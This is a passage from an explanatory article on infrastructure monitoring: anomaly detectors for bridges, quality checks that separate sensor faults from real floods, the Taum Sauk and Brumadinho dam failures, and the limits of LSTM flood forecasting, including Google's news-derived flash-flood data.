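A high D² score means only that the readings are unusual for the weather. Brincker and colleagues describe four levels of damage detection: noticing a change, locating it, measuring how bad it is, and estimating how long the structure will last. D² only notices a change, but a mayor deciding whether to close a bridge needs something closer to an estimate of how long it will last.

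### A training period without a hard winter

A detector can't correct for weather missing from its training data. The figures in this example are again invented. During a mild training year, with temperatures between 2 and 30 °C, a bridge's frequency in Hz follows the line 4.00 − 0.005T, where T is the temperature in °C, and varies around it by 0.02 Hz. The threshold for D² is 11.

The next winter, the temperature falls to −8 °C. The line predicts a frequency of 4.04 Hz, but the frozen ground and road surface have raised the actual frequency to 4.30 Hz. The measured frequency is 13 standard deviations above the prediction, so D² is 169 and the detector raises an alarm even though the bridge is undamaged.

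If damage has lowered the frequency by 5%, about as much as the worst pier settlement did on Z24, the frozen bridge vibrates at about 4.085 Hz, close to the line's prediction. D² is then about 5, too low to trigger an alarm, although the undamaged bridge would trigger one in the same winter.

A milder version of this happened in a test on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge, a concrete bridge over the A7 motorway near Hamburg. Neumann and colleagues trained detectors on its strain readings from July 2023 to the start of February 2024. On 22 February the test team began placing sandbags on the bridge, 680 kilograms at first and 2,160 by the end. Every alarm in the three weeks between training and loading was false, because nothing had changed on the bridge.

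One detector, which treated the effects of temperature and humidity as separate and added them up, raised 13 false alarms. A more flexible one, which allowed these effects to depend on each other, raised 65 and detected the sandbags less often. Neumann and colleagues suggest that February brought combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or missing in the training data, so the flexible detector had little data on which to base its predictions.

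Three weeks of readings at ten-minute intervals is about 3,000 if none were missing, so the reported counts of false alarms correspond to rates of roughly 0.4% and 2%. The threshold was meant to allow 0.1%, so even the better detector raised about four times as many false alarms as intended, although the weather had not been extreme.

The same problem affects dams, where the rare condition is often a full reservoir. Engineers commonly model a piezometer's readings from the reservoir level and the season. If a flood fills the reservoir higher than at any time in the training period, the model has to extrapolate when the dam is under most load, much as a rating curve does at the top of a flood.

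### A training period on a damaged structure

The assumption that the structure was sound when the training data were collected can also be wrong. The KW51 bridge is an example, though few papers that use its data discuss this at length. According to *Monitoring data for railway bridge KW51 in Leuven, Belgium* (2020), workers strengthened the bridge after damage was observed. The data treated as normal therefore come from a bridge with known defects, and the anomaly that detectors have to find is the repair.

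This is a reasonable test of whether a detector can detect change. But a detector trained the same way and used for ongoing monitoring would have treated the defects as normal and raised an alarm when the bridge's condition improved.

Slow damage can also get into the training data when operators refit a detector every year to account for new traffic or a new road surface. If corrosion reduces a bridge's stiffness by half a percent each year, every refit includes the latest loss in the normal baseline. After 20 years the bridge has lost about 10% of its stiffness without a single unusual reading. Keeping the first year's model and comparing it with the newest one would reveal the change.

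### How well detectors do on real bridges

In *Novel Anomaly Detection for Robust Dynamic Monitoring of Bridges under Freezing Impacts*, Chen, Xu and colleagues tested a machine-learning detector that uses only the bridge's frequencies, with no temperature readings. On the Z24 bridge, it raised one false alarm in 695 readings taken before damage and caught all 457 taken after. A detector based on a deep neural network did worse, and its scores for the frozen but undamaged bridge overlapped with its scores for the damaged bridge.

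On KW51, Chen and colleagues' detector missed six of the 441 readings taken after the repair and raised one false alarm. They report a false-alarm rate of 0.037%, which is one false alarm in all 2,688 readings from before the repair, but the detector had been trained on 2,419 of those. For the 269 readings not used in training, the rate is 0.37%.

The test also provides less evidence about frost than the paper's title suggests. The readings seem to be in time order, with the earliest used for training. The repair of KW51 began in mid-May, and the damage tests on Z24 were under way in August, so the test readings from the undamaged bridges probably came from spring and summer. The detector had already trained on the frosts. The results show that it can learn the effects of a winter in its training data, which is useful, but they don't show how it would handle a harsher one.

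Neumann and colleagues had only four months of training data for KW51 because some temperature and humidity readings were missing. Adjusting the scatter for temperature removed most of the cluster of false alarms in cold weather. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, detected the repair one to three days before the other methods, but with a lower threshold it also raised a small cluster of false alarms around the end of January.

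Both groups worked with stored data, so nobody had to close a bridge or send out an inspector when the score crossed the threshold. Their false-alarm rates are a guide to what an operator might see in service, but they are probably too low, because researchers usually choose which frequencies to use and how to fill gaps after seeing the data.

### Why real damage data are scarce

A model trained only on normal readings can detect a change, but to recognise a particular kind of damage it normally needs labelled examples, and few exist. Serious damage is rare, owners repair it when they find it, and researchers can't cut the tendons of a bridge in use to create examples. They could damage Z24 only because it was about to be demolished. Its data don't transfer easily to other bridges, which have different frequencies and respond differently to frost.

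Researchers therefore use substitutes for damage, such as added weights. A weight changes the readings, as damage does, but leaves the structure intact and can be removed afterwards. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) used a mass of 21.6 or 64.4 grams on a model bridge in a laboratory, and researchers in Hamburg used the sandbags.

Another substitute is a computer simulation. In *Damage identification for bridges using machine learning*, Qiu, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) built a model of KW51, weakened one section of its arches at a time, and trained classifiers to locate the damage and estimate its severity. They report high accuracy, but the simulated bridge's frequencies differed from the real ones by about 7% on average, and one important vertical mode was at 2.07 Hz in the simulation and 2.43 Hz on the bridge. The mildest damage they simulated was a 5%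 loss of stiffness in one of nine sections. Even if the whole bridge lost 5% of its stiffness, its frequencies would fall by only about 2.5%, so the simulation's error is larger than the change the classifiers have to detect. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they accounted only partly for the weather.

High accuracy on simulated damage shows that a classifier can distinguish one simulation from another. Results from the Z24 bridge are better evidence because the damage was real, but they come from only one bridge, which was deliberately damaged over a few weeks.

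*Ponte Moesa Campagnola* (2025) describes a bridge that researchers damaged in controlled, increasing steps. *Monitoring Data of the openLAB Research Bridge* describes a plan to measure a 45-metre research bridge for a full year, then load it until it is severely damaged while also damaging or manipulating some of its sensors. The year of normal readings should include a winter, though not necessarily a hard one. Neither bridge will provide a record of slow corrosion, which can take decades and is hard to speed up.

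## How to tell a failed sensor from a real event

When a reading looks wrong, either the instrument has failed or something has happened to the river or structure. Usually, software first tries to determine which by running a series of checks. Most of these simply compare the reading with fixed rules and do not use AI.

The US Integrated Ocean Observing System's manual for water-level gauges (IOOS, 2021) describes eleven of these checks and gives example thresholds, which operators are supposed to replace with local ones. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of Stream Flow Observations* (2018) describes nine, in much the same order.

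Each check attaches a flag to the reading. Flag 1 means pass, 3 means "suspect or of high interest", 4 means fail and 9 means missing. It makes sense for flag 3 to cover both cases, because software often can't tell a bad reading from an important one. But a program that keeps only readings with flag 1 will discard the important readings along with the bad ones.

### The checks, in order

The software first checks whether a reading arrived on time and in the right format. This catches dead data links and garbled messages, but not an old reading with a new timestamp. If the message includes a unit, the software can check that it matches the expected one. Datum errors are harder to spot, so IOOS tells operators to send the datum with every reading. A strict time limit can reject real flood data, since a data link that fails in a storm may deliver an hour of good readings late and all at once.

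The next check is for physical range. In IOOS's example, a reading fails if it is outside the sensor's limits of −0.5 and 10 metres. A reading above 5 metres, a limit the operator chose, is marked suspect. This check catches electrical faults and some unit errors, but it can also reject a record flood, because operators tend to base their limits on past floods. IOOS's seasonal version of the check has no fail flag, because extreme water levels can occur in any season.

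The rate-of-change check flags large jumps between consecutive readings. One of IOOS's suggested limits is three times the standard deviation of the previous 25 hours of readings. This limit works badly on a quiet river. Suppose the level has varied with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and then starts to rise by 5 centimetres every six minutes. The limit is 3 centimetres, so the check flags the first four readings of the flood. By the fifth, the flood has raised the standard deviation to about 2 centimetres and the limit to about 6, so the reading passes. The check is therefore strictest at the start of a flood, when a warning would be most useful. IOOS doesn't give this check a fail flag either.

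A spike check compares each reading with the average of the readings before and after it. In IOOS's example, a difference of more than 20 centimetres is a failure. If a flash flood produces readings of 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.6 metres, the 2.5 fails because it is 95 centimetres above the average of its neighbours. The last reading before the flood fails too. The check also can't run on a reading until the next one arrives.

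The stuck-value check flags a reading as suspect if it is the third identical one in a row and as a failure if it is the fifth. It catches frozen sensors and loggers that keep repeating their last value, but it also flags correct readings from rivers that are steady. In a ravine that is dry for most of the year, a working gauge would fail the check all day, so the operator may well switch the check off and lose its protection against jammed gauges.

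Readings can also flatten because the water is too high to measure. On 2 October 2015, the tide at Wachapreague, Virginia, rose above the gauge's upper limit, and the readings levelled off there. IOOS uses this as an example of bad data and lists five checks that could detect it. The readings gave the wrong height, but they showed that the water had reached at least the gauge's limit, so a program that deletes them removes evidence of the flood.

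Software can also compare a gauge with its neighbours, which IOOS considers potentially the most useful check. Ideally, the operator installs two instruments of different types side by side and services them at different times. Ice, or occasionally a bees' nest in the horn, can stop a radar gauge from measuring the water level without affecting a pressure gauge. Gauges further apart are harder to compare, because a cloudburst over one tributary or a burst debris dam between two gauges makes their readings differ even when both are working.

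Water also takes time to travel between gauges. IOOS shows similar spikes at two neighbouring river gauges and explains that each confirms the other in hindsight, but that in real time only the earlier spike can confirm the later one. So when a gauge records the first sign of a flood, which gives the most lead time, no other gauge can confirm it yet.

The last check compares the reading with a prediction, such as a tide table, a river model or a calculation of how fast a reservoir should fill. This can catch datum errors and stuck values that look normal on their own. It can also reject correct readings of events the prediction leaves out, such as an unannounced dam release or a bridge blocked by debris. If the prediction used the suspect gauge's earlier readings, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the gauge is working. IOOS also describes comparing a sudden change in water level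 with a change in another variable, such as wind, but in 2021 it doubted that anyone was doing this in real time.

Slow drift is the main gap in real-time checks. According to IOOS, these checks can't detect it because each reading is close to the one before. Comparison with a second instrument can reveal drift, but only once the two sets of readings differ enough.

### A two-metre jump

In an invented example, a gauge jumps by two metres between readings, and nine in ten such jumps at this gauge have been faults. A filter that rejects every such jump is right 90% of the time, but it also rejects every flash flood that causes one.

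A better filter would use rainfall data. Suppose rain on the upstream weather radar is 30 times more likely with a real flood than with a fault. The odds of a flood are 1 to 9 before checking the radar. If it shows rain, multiplying those odds by 30 gives 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%.

A radar image that shows no rain is evidence of a sensor fault. If radar shows rain before 90% of real floods and 3% of faults, which gives the same ratio of 30, it shows no rain before 10% of floods and 97% of faults. A dry image then lowers the odds of a flood to about 1 to 87, a probability of about 1%. It would still be a bad reason to ignore a jump in the reading below a dam, because a dam can fail in dry weather.

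The ratio of 30 holds only if faults are mostly unrelated to the weather, but storms cut power and wash debris under gauges. If rain accompanies 30% of faults instead of 3%, the ratio falls to 3 and the probability of a flood falls to 25%. An operator who calculated the ratio from faults in dry months would be far too confident that a flood was real.

More evidence helps if it is independent. Suppose an upstream gauge has also jumped, and this is ten times as likely with a flood as with a fault. With the original rain figures, the probability of a flood rises to about 97%. But if both gauges send their readings through the same faulty relay, the second jump adds almost no evidence of a flood.

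### Two-out-of-three voting

Operators of dams and other critical equipment can install three sensors to measure the same thing and act when at least two show a dangerous reading. One faulty sensor then can't cause a false alarm by reading high or a missed event by reading low. The false alarm could happen if any single sensor could trigger the alarm, and the missed event could happen if all three had to agree.

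If each sensor has a probability p of having failed, and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more have failed is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%, or roughly one time in 3,400.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three. This shared cause has a probability of 0.1%, which leaves each sensor with a 0.9% chance of failing by itself. The probability that two or more have failed is now about 0.12%, four times as high as when all failures were independent. Adding two more sensors and requiring three out of five to agree would lower it only to about 0.10%, because the shared cause would disable the new sensors too. Giving one of the original three a separate power supply or a different way of measuring would help more.

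Voting among three sensors by taking the middle reading protects against a single failed sensor better than averaging does. If one sensor reads 3 metres too low, the average is 1 metre too low, but the middle reading is still about right. Voting also needs sensors that measure the same water. If three gauges are spread along a river, voting will reject the first one to register a flood because the other two still show normal levels.

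### Sensor faults and structural damage

A drifting strain gauge and a slowly growing crack can produce the same trend. Researchers usually try to tell them apart by comparing sensors, since damage should affect several sensors consistently and a fault should affect only one. They can install a spare sensor beside each original or, more cheaply, use the other sensors to calculate what each one should read. *Identification of combined sensor faults in structural health monitoring systems* (Al-Nasser, Al-Zuriqat and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods.

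In *The value of monitoring a structural health monitoring system*, Giordano, Quqa and Limongelli (2023) classify drift, a constant offset, a wrong scale and extra noise as "soft" sensor faults, because information about the structure may still be recoverable from the data, whereas "hard" faults, such as a sensor that outputs a constant value, leave no recoverable information.

Three studies from 2025 tested ways to find or classify these faults. In *Comparison on Sensor Fault Detection Techniques for SHM Systems*, Bartels, Meyer zu Westerhausen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly bent a steel specimen with nine strain gauges, one of which drifted, and compared three ways of finding the bad gauge. The Mahalanobis distance, a score that many damage detectors also use, was the fastest and most accurate. Linear regression was very fast but very imprecise, and a neural network was fairly accurate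 but very slow.

*Probabilistic Sensor Fault Detection in Bridge Structural Health Monitoring Systems* (2025) reports that the Mahalanobis distance accurately detected offset, drift and scale faults when applied to the Nibelungen Bridge, a concrete bridge in Worms, Germany. In *Matched Filtering-Based Sensor Fault Classification for Structural Health Monitoring Systems*, Bartels, Qian and Todd (2025) classified faults by comparing the data with the typical shape of each fault. They based the test on a real 9-metre lattice mast, but the measurements were synthetic.

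One drifting gauge out of nine on a simple steel specimen is easy to identify because the other eight are working, all nine are close together, and the load follows a regular cycle. Sensors on a bridge agree less closely, even when they all work, because of traffic, uneven sunshine and perhaps the age of several sensors.

In *A deep-learning-based approach towards identifying combined faults in structural health monitoring* (2024), Al-Nasser, Al-Zuriqat and colleagues recorded 90 minutes of data from four working accelerometers on a 35-metre footbridge near Thessaloniki, Greece. They added artificial faults to the data, alone and in pairs, and trained a neural network for each sensor to recognise 17 types of fault. The least accurate network was right 90.3% of the time, but the test data came from the same 90 minutes as the training data, so the experiment did not show whether the networks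 would work on another day or in another season.

Al-Nasser and colleagues also gave that network about seven minutes of data from an accelerometer with real faults. It identified four stretches of combined faults, such as drift with an offset, which they checked by eye against a working sensor nearby. This is reasonable evidence that the network detected a problem, but weaker evidence that it classified each fault correctly.

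Local damage is harder to distinguish from a sensor fault. A small crack may change the reading of the nearest strain gauge but not those of the other eight, and these methods treat that pattern as a fault. The footbridge test had only faults, so researchers need tests with real damage and real faults on the same structure to find out how often the methods mistake damage for a fault.

### What an alarm means if the sensor may be faulty

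Giordano and colleagues treat both the condition of the structure and the condition of the sensor as unknown. The table illustrates this with an invented example in which 1% of bridges are damaged, 5% of monitoring systems are faulty, and a faulty system raises an alarm half the time, whether or not the bridge is damaged.

| Bridge | Monitoring system | Cases per 100,000 | Chance of an alarm | Alarms |
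|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | Working | 950 | 90% | 855 |
| Sound | Working | 94,050 | 1% | 941 |
| Damaged | Faulty | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Sound | Faulty | 4,950 | 50% | 2,475 |

Of the 4,296 alarms, 880 come from damaged bridges, so a bridge with an alarm has a 20% chance of being damaged. If an engineer first confirms that the system is working, only the top two rows apply and the chance rises to 48%. If she finds it faulty, the chance returns to 1%, as it was before the alarm. Giordano and colleagues point out that this check is useful only if its result can change what the owner does. They also warn that fault checks are imperfect and can reject working sensors.

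Their method assumes that the sensor's condition doesn't depend on the structure's, on the grounds that sensors can keep working in a damaged structure if it doesn't collapse. The assumption fails in the worst events, because a collapse or a flood can destroy the sensors too, as the 2024 flood did in the Poyo ravine. Software that treats a loss of readings only as a sensor fault would ignore this possible evidence of a real event. If a gauge stops reporting right after a steep rise, the operator should suspect a flood at least as much as a flat battery.

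### Taum Sauk, 2005

Two dam disasters illustrate opposite problems, though neither was an AI failure. At Taum Sauk in Missouri, the sensor readings were wrong and plenty of evidence contradicted them.

The plant pumped water up to a hilltop reservoir, usually at night, and released it through turbines to generate electricity. The reservoir had no spillway, so only the pump controls kept it from overflowing. Before dawn on 14 December 2005, it overflowed, the embankment gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The water knocked a house off its foundation and injured three children, according to ENR's *Independent panel named to investigate Missouri reservoir failure*.

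Federal regulators appointed three engineers to find the cause of the breach. Their report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), explains that pressure sensors hanging on cables inside a plastic pipe measured the reservoir's water level. When the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir in 2004, it didn't bolt the pipe to the wall because the bolts would have pierced the liner. Currents from the pumps later pushed the pipe sideways. The cables were fixed at the top, so this pulled the sensors upwards, and they read low because there was less water above them.

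At 5:15 an operator stopped the last pump. The display showed the water a metre below the lowest point of the wall, but water was already flowing over the wall. The true level was probably 1.1 to 1.2 metres higher than the reading.

The readings were within the normal range, but two comparisons would have exposed the error. The previous morning, a separate pressure gauge in the power plant, at the other end of the water conduit, had shown a level 1.3 metres higher than the reservoir sensors did. The gauge was less precise, but its readings had closely matched theirs in the first three months of the year. During the last filling, the sensor readings also stayed flat for 12 minutes with both pumps running, when the level should have risen by about 60 centimetres. Hendron and colleagues think the sensors were rising as fast as the water.

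Staff had known for weeks that something was wrong. On 27 September they found the water only 10 centimetres below the top of the wall, higher than the display showed. One of the three sensors read 30 centimetres higher than the other two, so they removed it from the average and added 12 centimetres to the result.

The sensor they removed may have been the accurate one. If the displayed average was exact, that sensor's reading matched the water level they had just seen. But the e-mail describing this isn't fully consistent, because removing a high reading should lower the average, and the average given in the e-mail is slightly higher.

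In October, staff noticed that the pipe had moved and lowered the pumps' shutoff level by 60 centimetres. A fixed correction like this works when a sensor's error is constant, but this error kept changing as the pipe moved.

Voting among the sensors wouldn't have helped, because they were all in the same loose pipe. The backup system used a different technology, two probes that complete an electrical circuit when water touches them. They were 18 and 10 centimetres below the top of the wall beside them. But the embankment had settled unevenly, and that part of the wall was about 30 centimetres higher than the lowest point, so water could pour over the low point without touching either probe.

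AmerenUE had also changed the logic so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds to stop the pumps. Originally, either probe could stop them. The change prevents some false alarms but misses more real events. The water reached the lower probe according to some of the engineers' estimates, but it didn't reach the upper one in any of the estimates they considered most likely.

A Missouri Highway Patrol report found that employees had raised the probes so high that water never touched them, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). Hendron and colleagues found no record of when or why the probes were moved. An internal e-mail from October 2005 suggests that staff wanted to stop ordinary waves from shutting down the pumps.

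Employees told the Associated Press that Ameren filled the reservoir as high as possible because every foot of water was worth money, and nobody was on site at night to watch it (Southeast Missourian, *Report shows Ameren Corp moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*). The state's utility regulator later called the collapse avoidable and blamed Ameren's management (Southeast Missourian, *PSC*).

### Brumadinho, 2019

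A dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil on 25 January 2019. By that December, about 260 people were dead and about a dozen were missing, according to Mining Magazine's *Brumadinho dam failure due to poor drainage, according to Vale report*. The mining company Vale had fitted the dam with instruments that measured water pressure, internal movement and surface movement.

Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* that none of these instruments detected any significant change before the collapse. A drone video from a week earlier showed no signs of distress either. The slope collapsed in less than 10 seconds, as the loose, wet, brittle waste inside suddenly lost its strength and flowed like a heavy liquid. The panel attributed this to slow internal movement combined with a small loss of strength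 from heavy rain.

Satellite images analysed after the collapse showed movement in the previous year, at less than 36 millimetres a year and somewhat faster in the wet season. The panel judged this consistent with ordinary long-term settlement and insufficient by itself to predict a failure. A commentary published by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2020) called the lack of warning a great surprise that implied an extremely brittle collapse.

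There is also an unconfirmed allegation that staff blamed equipment faults for abnormal readings before the collapse. The panel's summary does not support it, but the instrument records leave some room for doubt. The Expert Panel's *Appendix C Historical Instrumentation Data* (2019) explains that Vale fitted 49 of the dam's piezometers with automatic sensors in August 2018, but 46 of them began sending readings every five minutes only on 10 January 2019, 15 days before the collapse. That was too short a time to learn what normal five-minute readings looked like over a whole wet season.

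The panel also had to separate faults from real changes. It left out data with anomalies that looked like errors, and readings from 11 piezometers whose heights it couldn't verify. It excluded another 20 piezometers, installed in the last two months, because their positions were uncertain and their readings had not settled into a trend. These exclusions are sensible, but they make it harder for an outsider to rule out that some of the discarded readings showed a real change.

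The panel's independence is also open to question. Vale's lawyers appointed it, and it examined technical causes, not liability, according to Claims Journal (2019). The panel found no apparent distress, but critics say there were ample warning signs, according to Mining Weekly's *Vale dam disaster partially caused by excess water, panel report says*.

Both could be right, depending on what counts as a warning sign. Robertson and colleagues themselves describe the dam as steep and poorly drained, with a persistently high water level and a history of seepage, and say it had been close to failure for some time. Those are reasons to worry about a dam even when its readings are steady. A detector that flags only changes would have treated the high water level as normal, and checking the sensors for faults wouldn't have helped, because the readings could all have been correct.

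## How learned flood models use readings, and where they fail

Checking a reading shows only what the river is doing now. To estimate what it will do over the next few days, forecasters increasingly use learned models. Most of these are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) uses an LSTM, arguing that LSTMs still simulate rivers better than Transformers, the design behind most language models. The comparisons it cites are from 2022 and 2024, so newer Transformers may have caught up.

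### From rainfall to discharge

In a typical example, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs on 196 river catchments in Switzerland for *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. For each day, the network receives the rainfall, lowest and highest temperature, sunshine, and water stored as snow, along with 22 fixed properties of the catchment, such as its area, slope, soil and glaciers. The fixed properties let one network serve many rivers, because it can learn that the same storm produces more runoff from steep rock than from flat farmland.

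The network works through the past 365 days in order. Its memory is a list of 64 numbers, the cell state, which it updates every day. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) describes the three gates that control this memory. The forget gate determines how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate how much new information to add, and the output gate how much of the result to pass on. For each number in the memory, the update is

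c = f × c_old + i × g

h = o × tanh(c)

Here c_old is yesterday's memory, g is the new information from today's weather, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, each between 0 and 1. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose yesterday's memory is 0.6, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new information is 0.8. The new memory is 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.94, and its tanh is about 0.74. With an output gate of 0.8, the network passes on about 0.59.

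Some of these numbers come to behave like stores of water, though nobody assigns them a meaning. Even without snow data, an LSTM can learn to delay the effect of winter precipitation on discharge until spring. After the last day, the network multiplies each of the 64 outputs by a weight and adds the results to get the discharge. As in Google's river model, this is a daily depth of water over the catchment. To forecast tomorrow's flow, an operator also supplies tomorrow's weather forecast, so any error in that forecast carries into the result.

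During training, software compares the network's predicted discharge with the measured discharge and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Baste and colleagues repeated this 20 times over ten years of data. The measured discharge is usually itself an estimate from a rating curve, so the network also learns the curve's errors.

Hydrologists usually score the result with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

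NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the measured flows and their average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. On five later years of data, the LSTMs of Baste and colleagues had a median score of 0.84 across the catchments. Two conventional models scored 0.64 and 0.50.

These are good results, but the score covers every day in the record, and most of those days had no flood. A model can score very well and still get the worst day in 20 years badly wrong.

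### When the gauge feed stops

The Swiss model uses no live gauge readings. Adding them helps because yesterday's flow is a strong clue to today's and corrects for rain that the weather data missed. Nearing, Klotz and colleagues (2022), in *Data assimilation and autoregression for using near-real-time streamflow observations*, tested this on 531 US catchments. Giving an LSTM the previous day's measured flow raised its median NSE from 0.796 to 0.879.

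An ordinary LSTM can't run if one of its inputs is missing. The simplest remedy is to fill the gap with the model's own estimate of the flow and add a flag marking whether each value came from the gauge or the model. The network must also be trained on records with gaps. A version trained on complete records relied on the gauge, and when readings stopped it could do worse than a model that had never used a gauge. Nearing and colleagues therefore hid half of the gauge readings during training. The resulting model did worse than the no-gauge model only when about 90% of the readings were missing.

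They also tried data assimilation, which leaves the gauge readings out of the inputs and uses them to adjust the network's memory until its recent output matches them. This method was slightly less accurate than feeding the readings in directly, but if the readings stop, the network carries on without adjustments. Upstream Tech says in *Data Assimilation and Autoregression for Using Near-Real-Time Streamflow Observations* that its commercial forecasts use a method of this kind and continue when live gauge feeds go down. This is a vendor's claim, and the forecasts that continue may not be accurate.

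Weather data can go missing too. Because the network uses the past year of weather data, one missing day leaves a gap in its input for the next 365 days. *How to deal w___ missing input data* (Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to handle such gaps. The best method, by a small margin, converts each weather provider's data into a list of numbers of the same length and averages the lists available that day. Google's operational river model uses this method with four weather products.

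How much a learned river model suffers when weather forecasts are unavailable depends on the river. *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (2025) reports that when researchers withheld forecasts from one such model, its skill fell only a little in US basins with plenty of data and few dams. The largest drop was in Indian basins with little data and heavily dam-regulated rivers, where flow depends on dam operators as well as the weather.

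These tests are more encouraging about ordinary outages than about outages during floods. Nearing et al. and Gauch et al. removed data at random, but real gauges often fail because of the flood, as six stations did in Valencia. A model can lose very few readings over a year and still lose all of them during the critical hours of a flood.

The tests also covered only missing readings, not corrupted ones. If a gauge jams at a low level, the flag still marks its readings as real measurements, which the model has learned to rely on. The model may then lower its forecast in the middle of a flood, with higher confidence than if the gauge had stopped reporting.

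Even a working gauge helps less with sudden floods. When the weather data missed a storm, Nearing and colleagues' model could still detect the flood from the gauge, but only one time step late. That was a full day, and a flash flood may be over by then.

### Why the largest floods come out too small

An LSTM of this kind has a ceiling on its forecasts. Each of the 64 outputs lies between −1 and 1, whatever the weather, and the discharge is a weighted sum of them. It can therefore never exceed

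maximum discharge = b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₆₄|

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Training fixes all of these, so more rain can't raise the limit.

Baste and colleagues calculated this limit for their Swiss model as 73 millimetres a day. For a catchment of 100 square kilometres, that is a daily average of about 84 cubic metres per second. The largest flood in the training data was 183 millimetres a day, or about 212 cubic metres per second over the same area. The model could not reproduce this flood even though it had processed it 20 times during training.

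In practice, the limit was even lower. The researchers took real days of heavy rain and replaced the rainfall with the amounts that Swiss engineers expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The model's highest discharge was 60 millimetres, after 304 millimetres of rain in one day. They then tried 1,000 millimetres a day for up to five days, far more than is realistic, and the discharge still didn't go above 60 millimetres.

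In the three catchments with the strongest response, rainfall increased by 39% between the 50-year and 300-year storms, but the LSTM's predicted peak rose by only 6%. Hydrologists would expect the peak to rise by at least the same percentage as the rain, because wet ground absorbs a smaller share of each additional millimetre. A hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional model that tracks the water, predicted a 51% rise.

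The ceiling explains only part of this. In the one-day storms, much of the memory was still below its limit, but the input gate had kept out most of the extra rain. Training probably contributes too. Only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, exceeded 73 millimetres, so a network that fits the other days well would improve little overall by fitting these. Baste and colleagues could not determine which cause mattered most.

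They tried several remedies, which the table compares. All figures are in millimetres a day.

| Model | Largest flood in training | Theoretical limit | Highest output in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| Larger network | 183 | 120 | about 75 |
| Larger network, Swiss and US data | 299 | about 194 | 110 |
| Training that penalises the largest errors more | 183 | 110 | 63 |
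| Hybrid model | 183 | none | 144 |

A larger network and more varied data clearly help, but even the best LSTM's predictions stayed well below the floods in its own training data. The hybrid's predictions went higher, but it had a lower overall score than the LSTM (0.79) and larger errors on the ordinary peaks in the test years. An agency could reasonably run both and investigate when their predictions differ.

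The storms in this experiment were artificial, so nobody knows how the rivers would have responded. The researchers changed the rainfall but not the temperature or sunshine, and they applied rainfall figures for single weather stations to whole catchments. LSTMs did better in an earlier experiment on US rivers, which kept the largest floods out of the training data. On the most extreme events, an LSTM beat one conventional model and was only slightly worse than another. The ceiling follows from the equations, so it doesn't depend on either experiment.

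The ceiling's effect on a warning depends on the warning threshold. If the original Swiss model had a threshold of 50 millimetres a day, it could still trigger a warning for a 183-millimetre flood, but it would greatly understate the flood's size, and a map based on it would leave out streets that were about to flood. With a threshold of 80 millimetres, it could never trigger a warning. An operator can avoid this by setting the threshold from the model's past output, for example at the level it exceeds once in 20 years, instead of from measured flows.

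### Google's river forecasts

Google is the best-known operator of LSTM flood forecasts. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nature, 2024), Nearing, Cohen and colleagues found that Google's model could predict extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as GloFAS, the leading conventional global system, could estimate them on the day. The comparison covered rivers where the model had no gauge data to learn from, as is the case in much of the world.

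Google Research says its forecasts of the most significant river floods now cover more than 2 billion people in 150 countries. Coverage means that Google publishes forecasts for a place, whatever their quality. Baste and colleagues measured the 73-millimetre ceiling on a small network trained on Swiss rivers, so that figure doesn't apply to Google's model. They suggest that training on a global database may give LSTMs an advantage in operational forecasting.

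### Flash-flood forecasts trained on the news

In March 2026 Google added forecasts of urban flash floods that don't use gauges. For each 20-by-20-kilometre square, an LSTM estimates whether a flash flood is likely in the next 24 hours, but it doesn't predict stage or discharge. Its inputs are satellite and other global rainfall data, weather forecasts, and fixed properties such as building density and how quickly the soil absorbs water.

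Google needed a record of past flash floods to train such a model, but most flooded streets have no gauge. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how Google used its language model, Gemini, to extract floods from news reports in 80 languages. Gemini had to separate reports of real floods from articles about warnings or policy, work out dates from phrases like "last Tuesday", and identify the street or neighbourhood. The result is a list of 2.6 million floods since 2000.

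In a manual review, 60% of the events had both the right place and the right time. Google counts 82% as accurate enough to be useful, for example because they had the right district or were within a day of the flood's peak. The other 18% are errors, and a model trained on the data may learn from them. *Groundsource*, a conference abstract (Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), gives different figures of about 800,000 events and an estimated 75% precision, and probably describes an earlier version.

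Google Research evaluated the forecasts by precision, the share of alerts that a flood followed, and recall, the share of floods that had an alert. For comparison, it estimated that flash-flood warnings from the US National Weather Service (NWS) have a precision of 44% and a recall of 22%. Google published its own model's scores only as maps coloured by country, and described them as similar to the NWS figures in many of the countries that floods affect most.

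NWS warnings cover small areas for a few hours, and Google converted them to 20-kilometre squares and 24-hour periods to match its own forecasts. Warning one valley an hour ahead is a different task from marking a whole square for the day, so the 22% recall doesn't show that the NWS misses 78% of flash floods. Google calculated the 44% precision from the news reports and the 22% recall from GDACS, a UN and European Commission database of mostly severe disasters. Because these are different lists of floods, the two figures can't sensibly be combined into one score.

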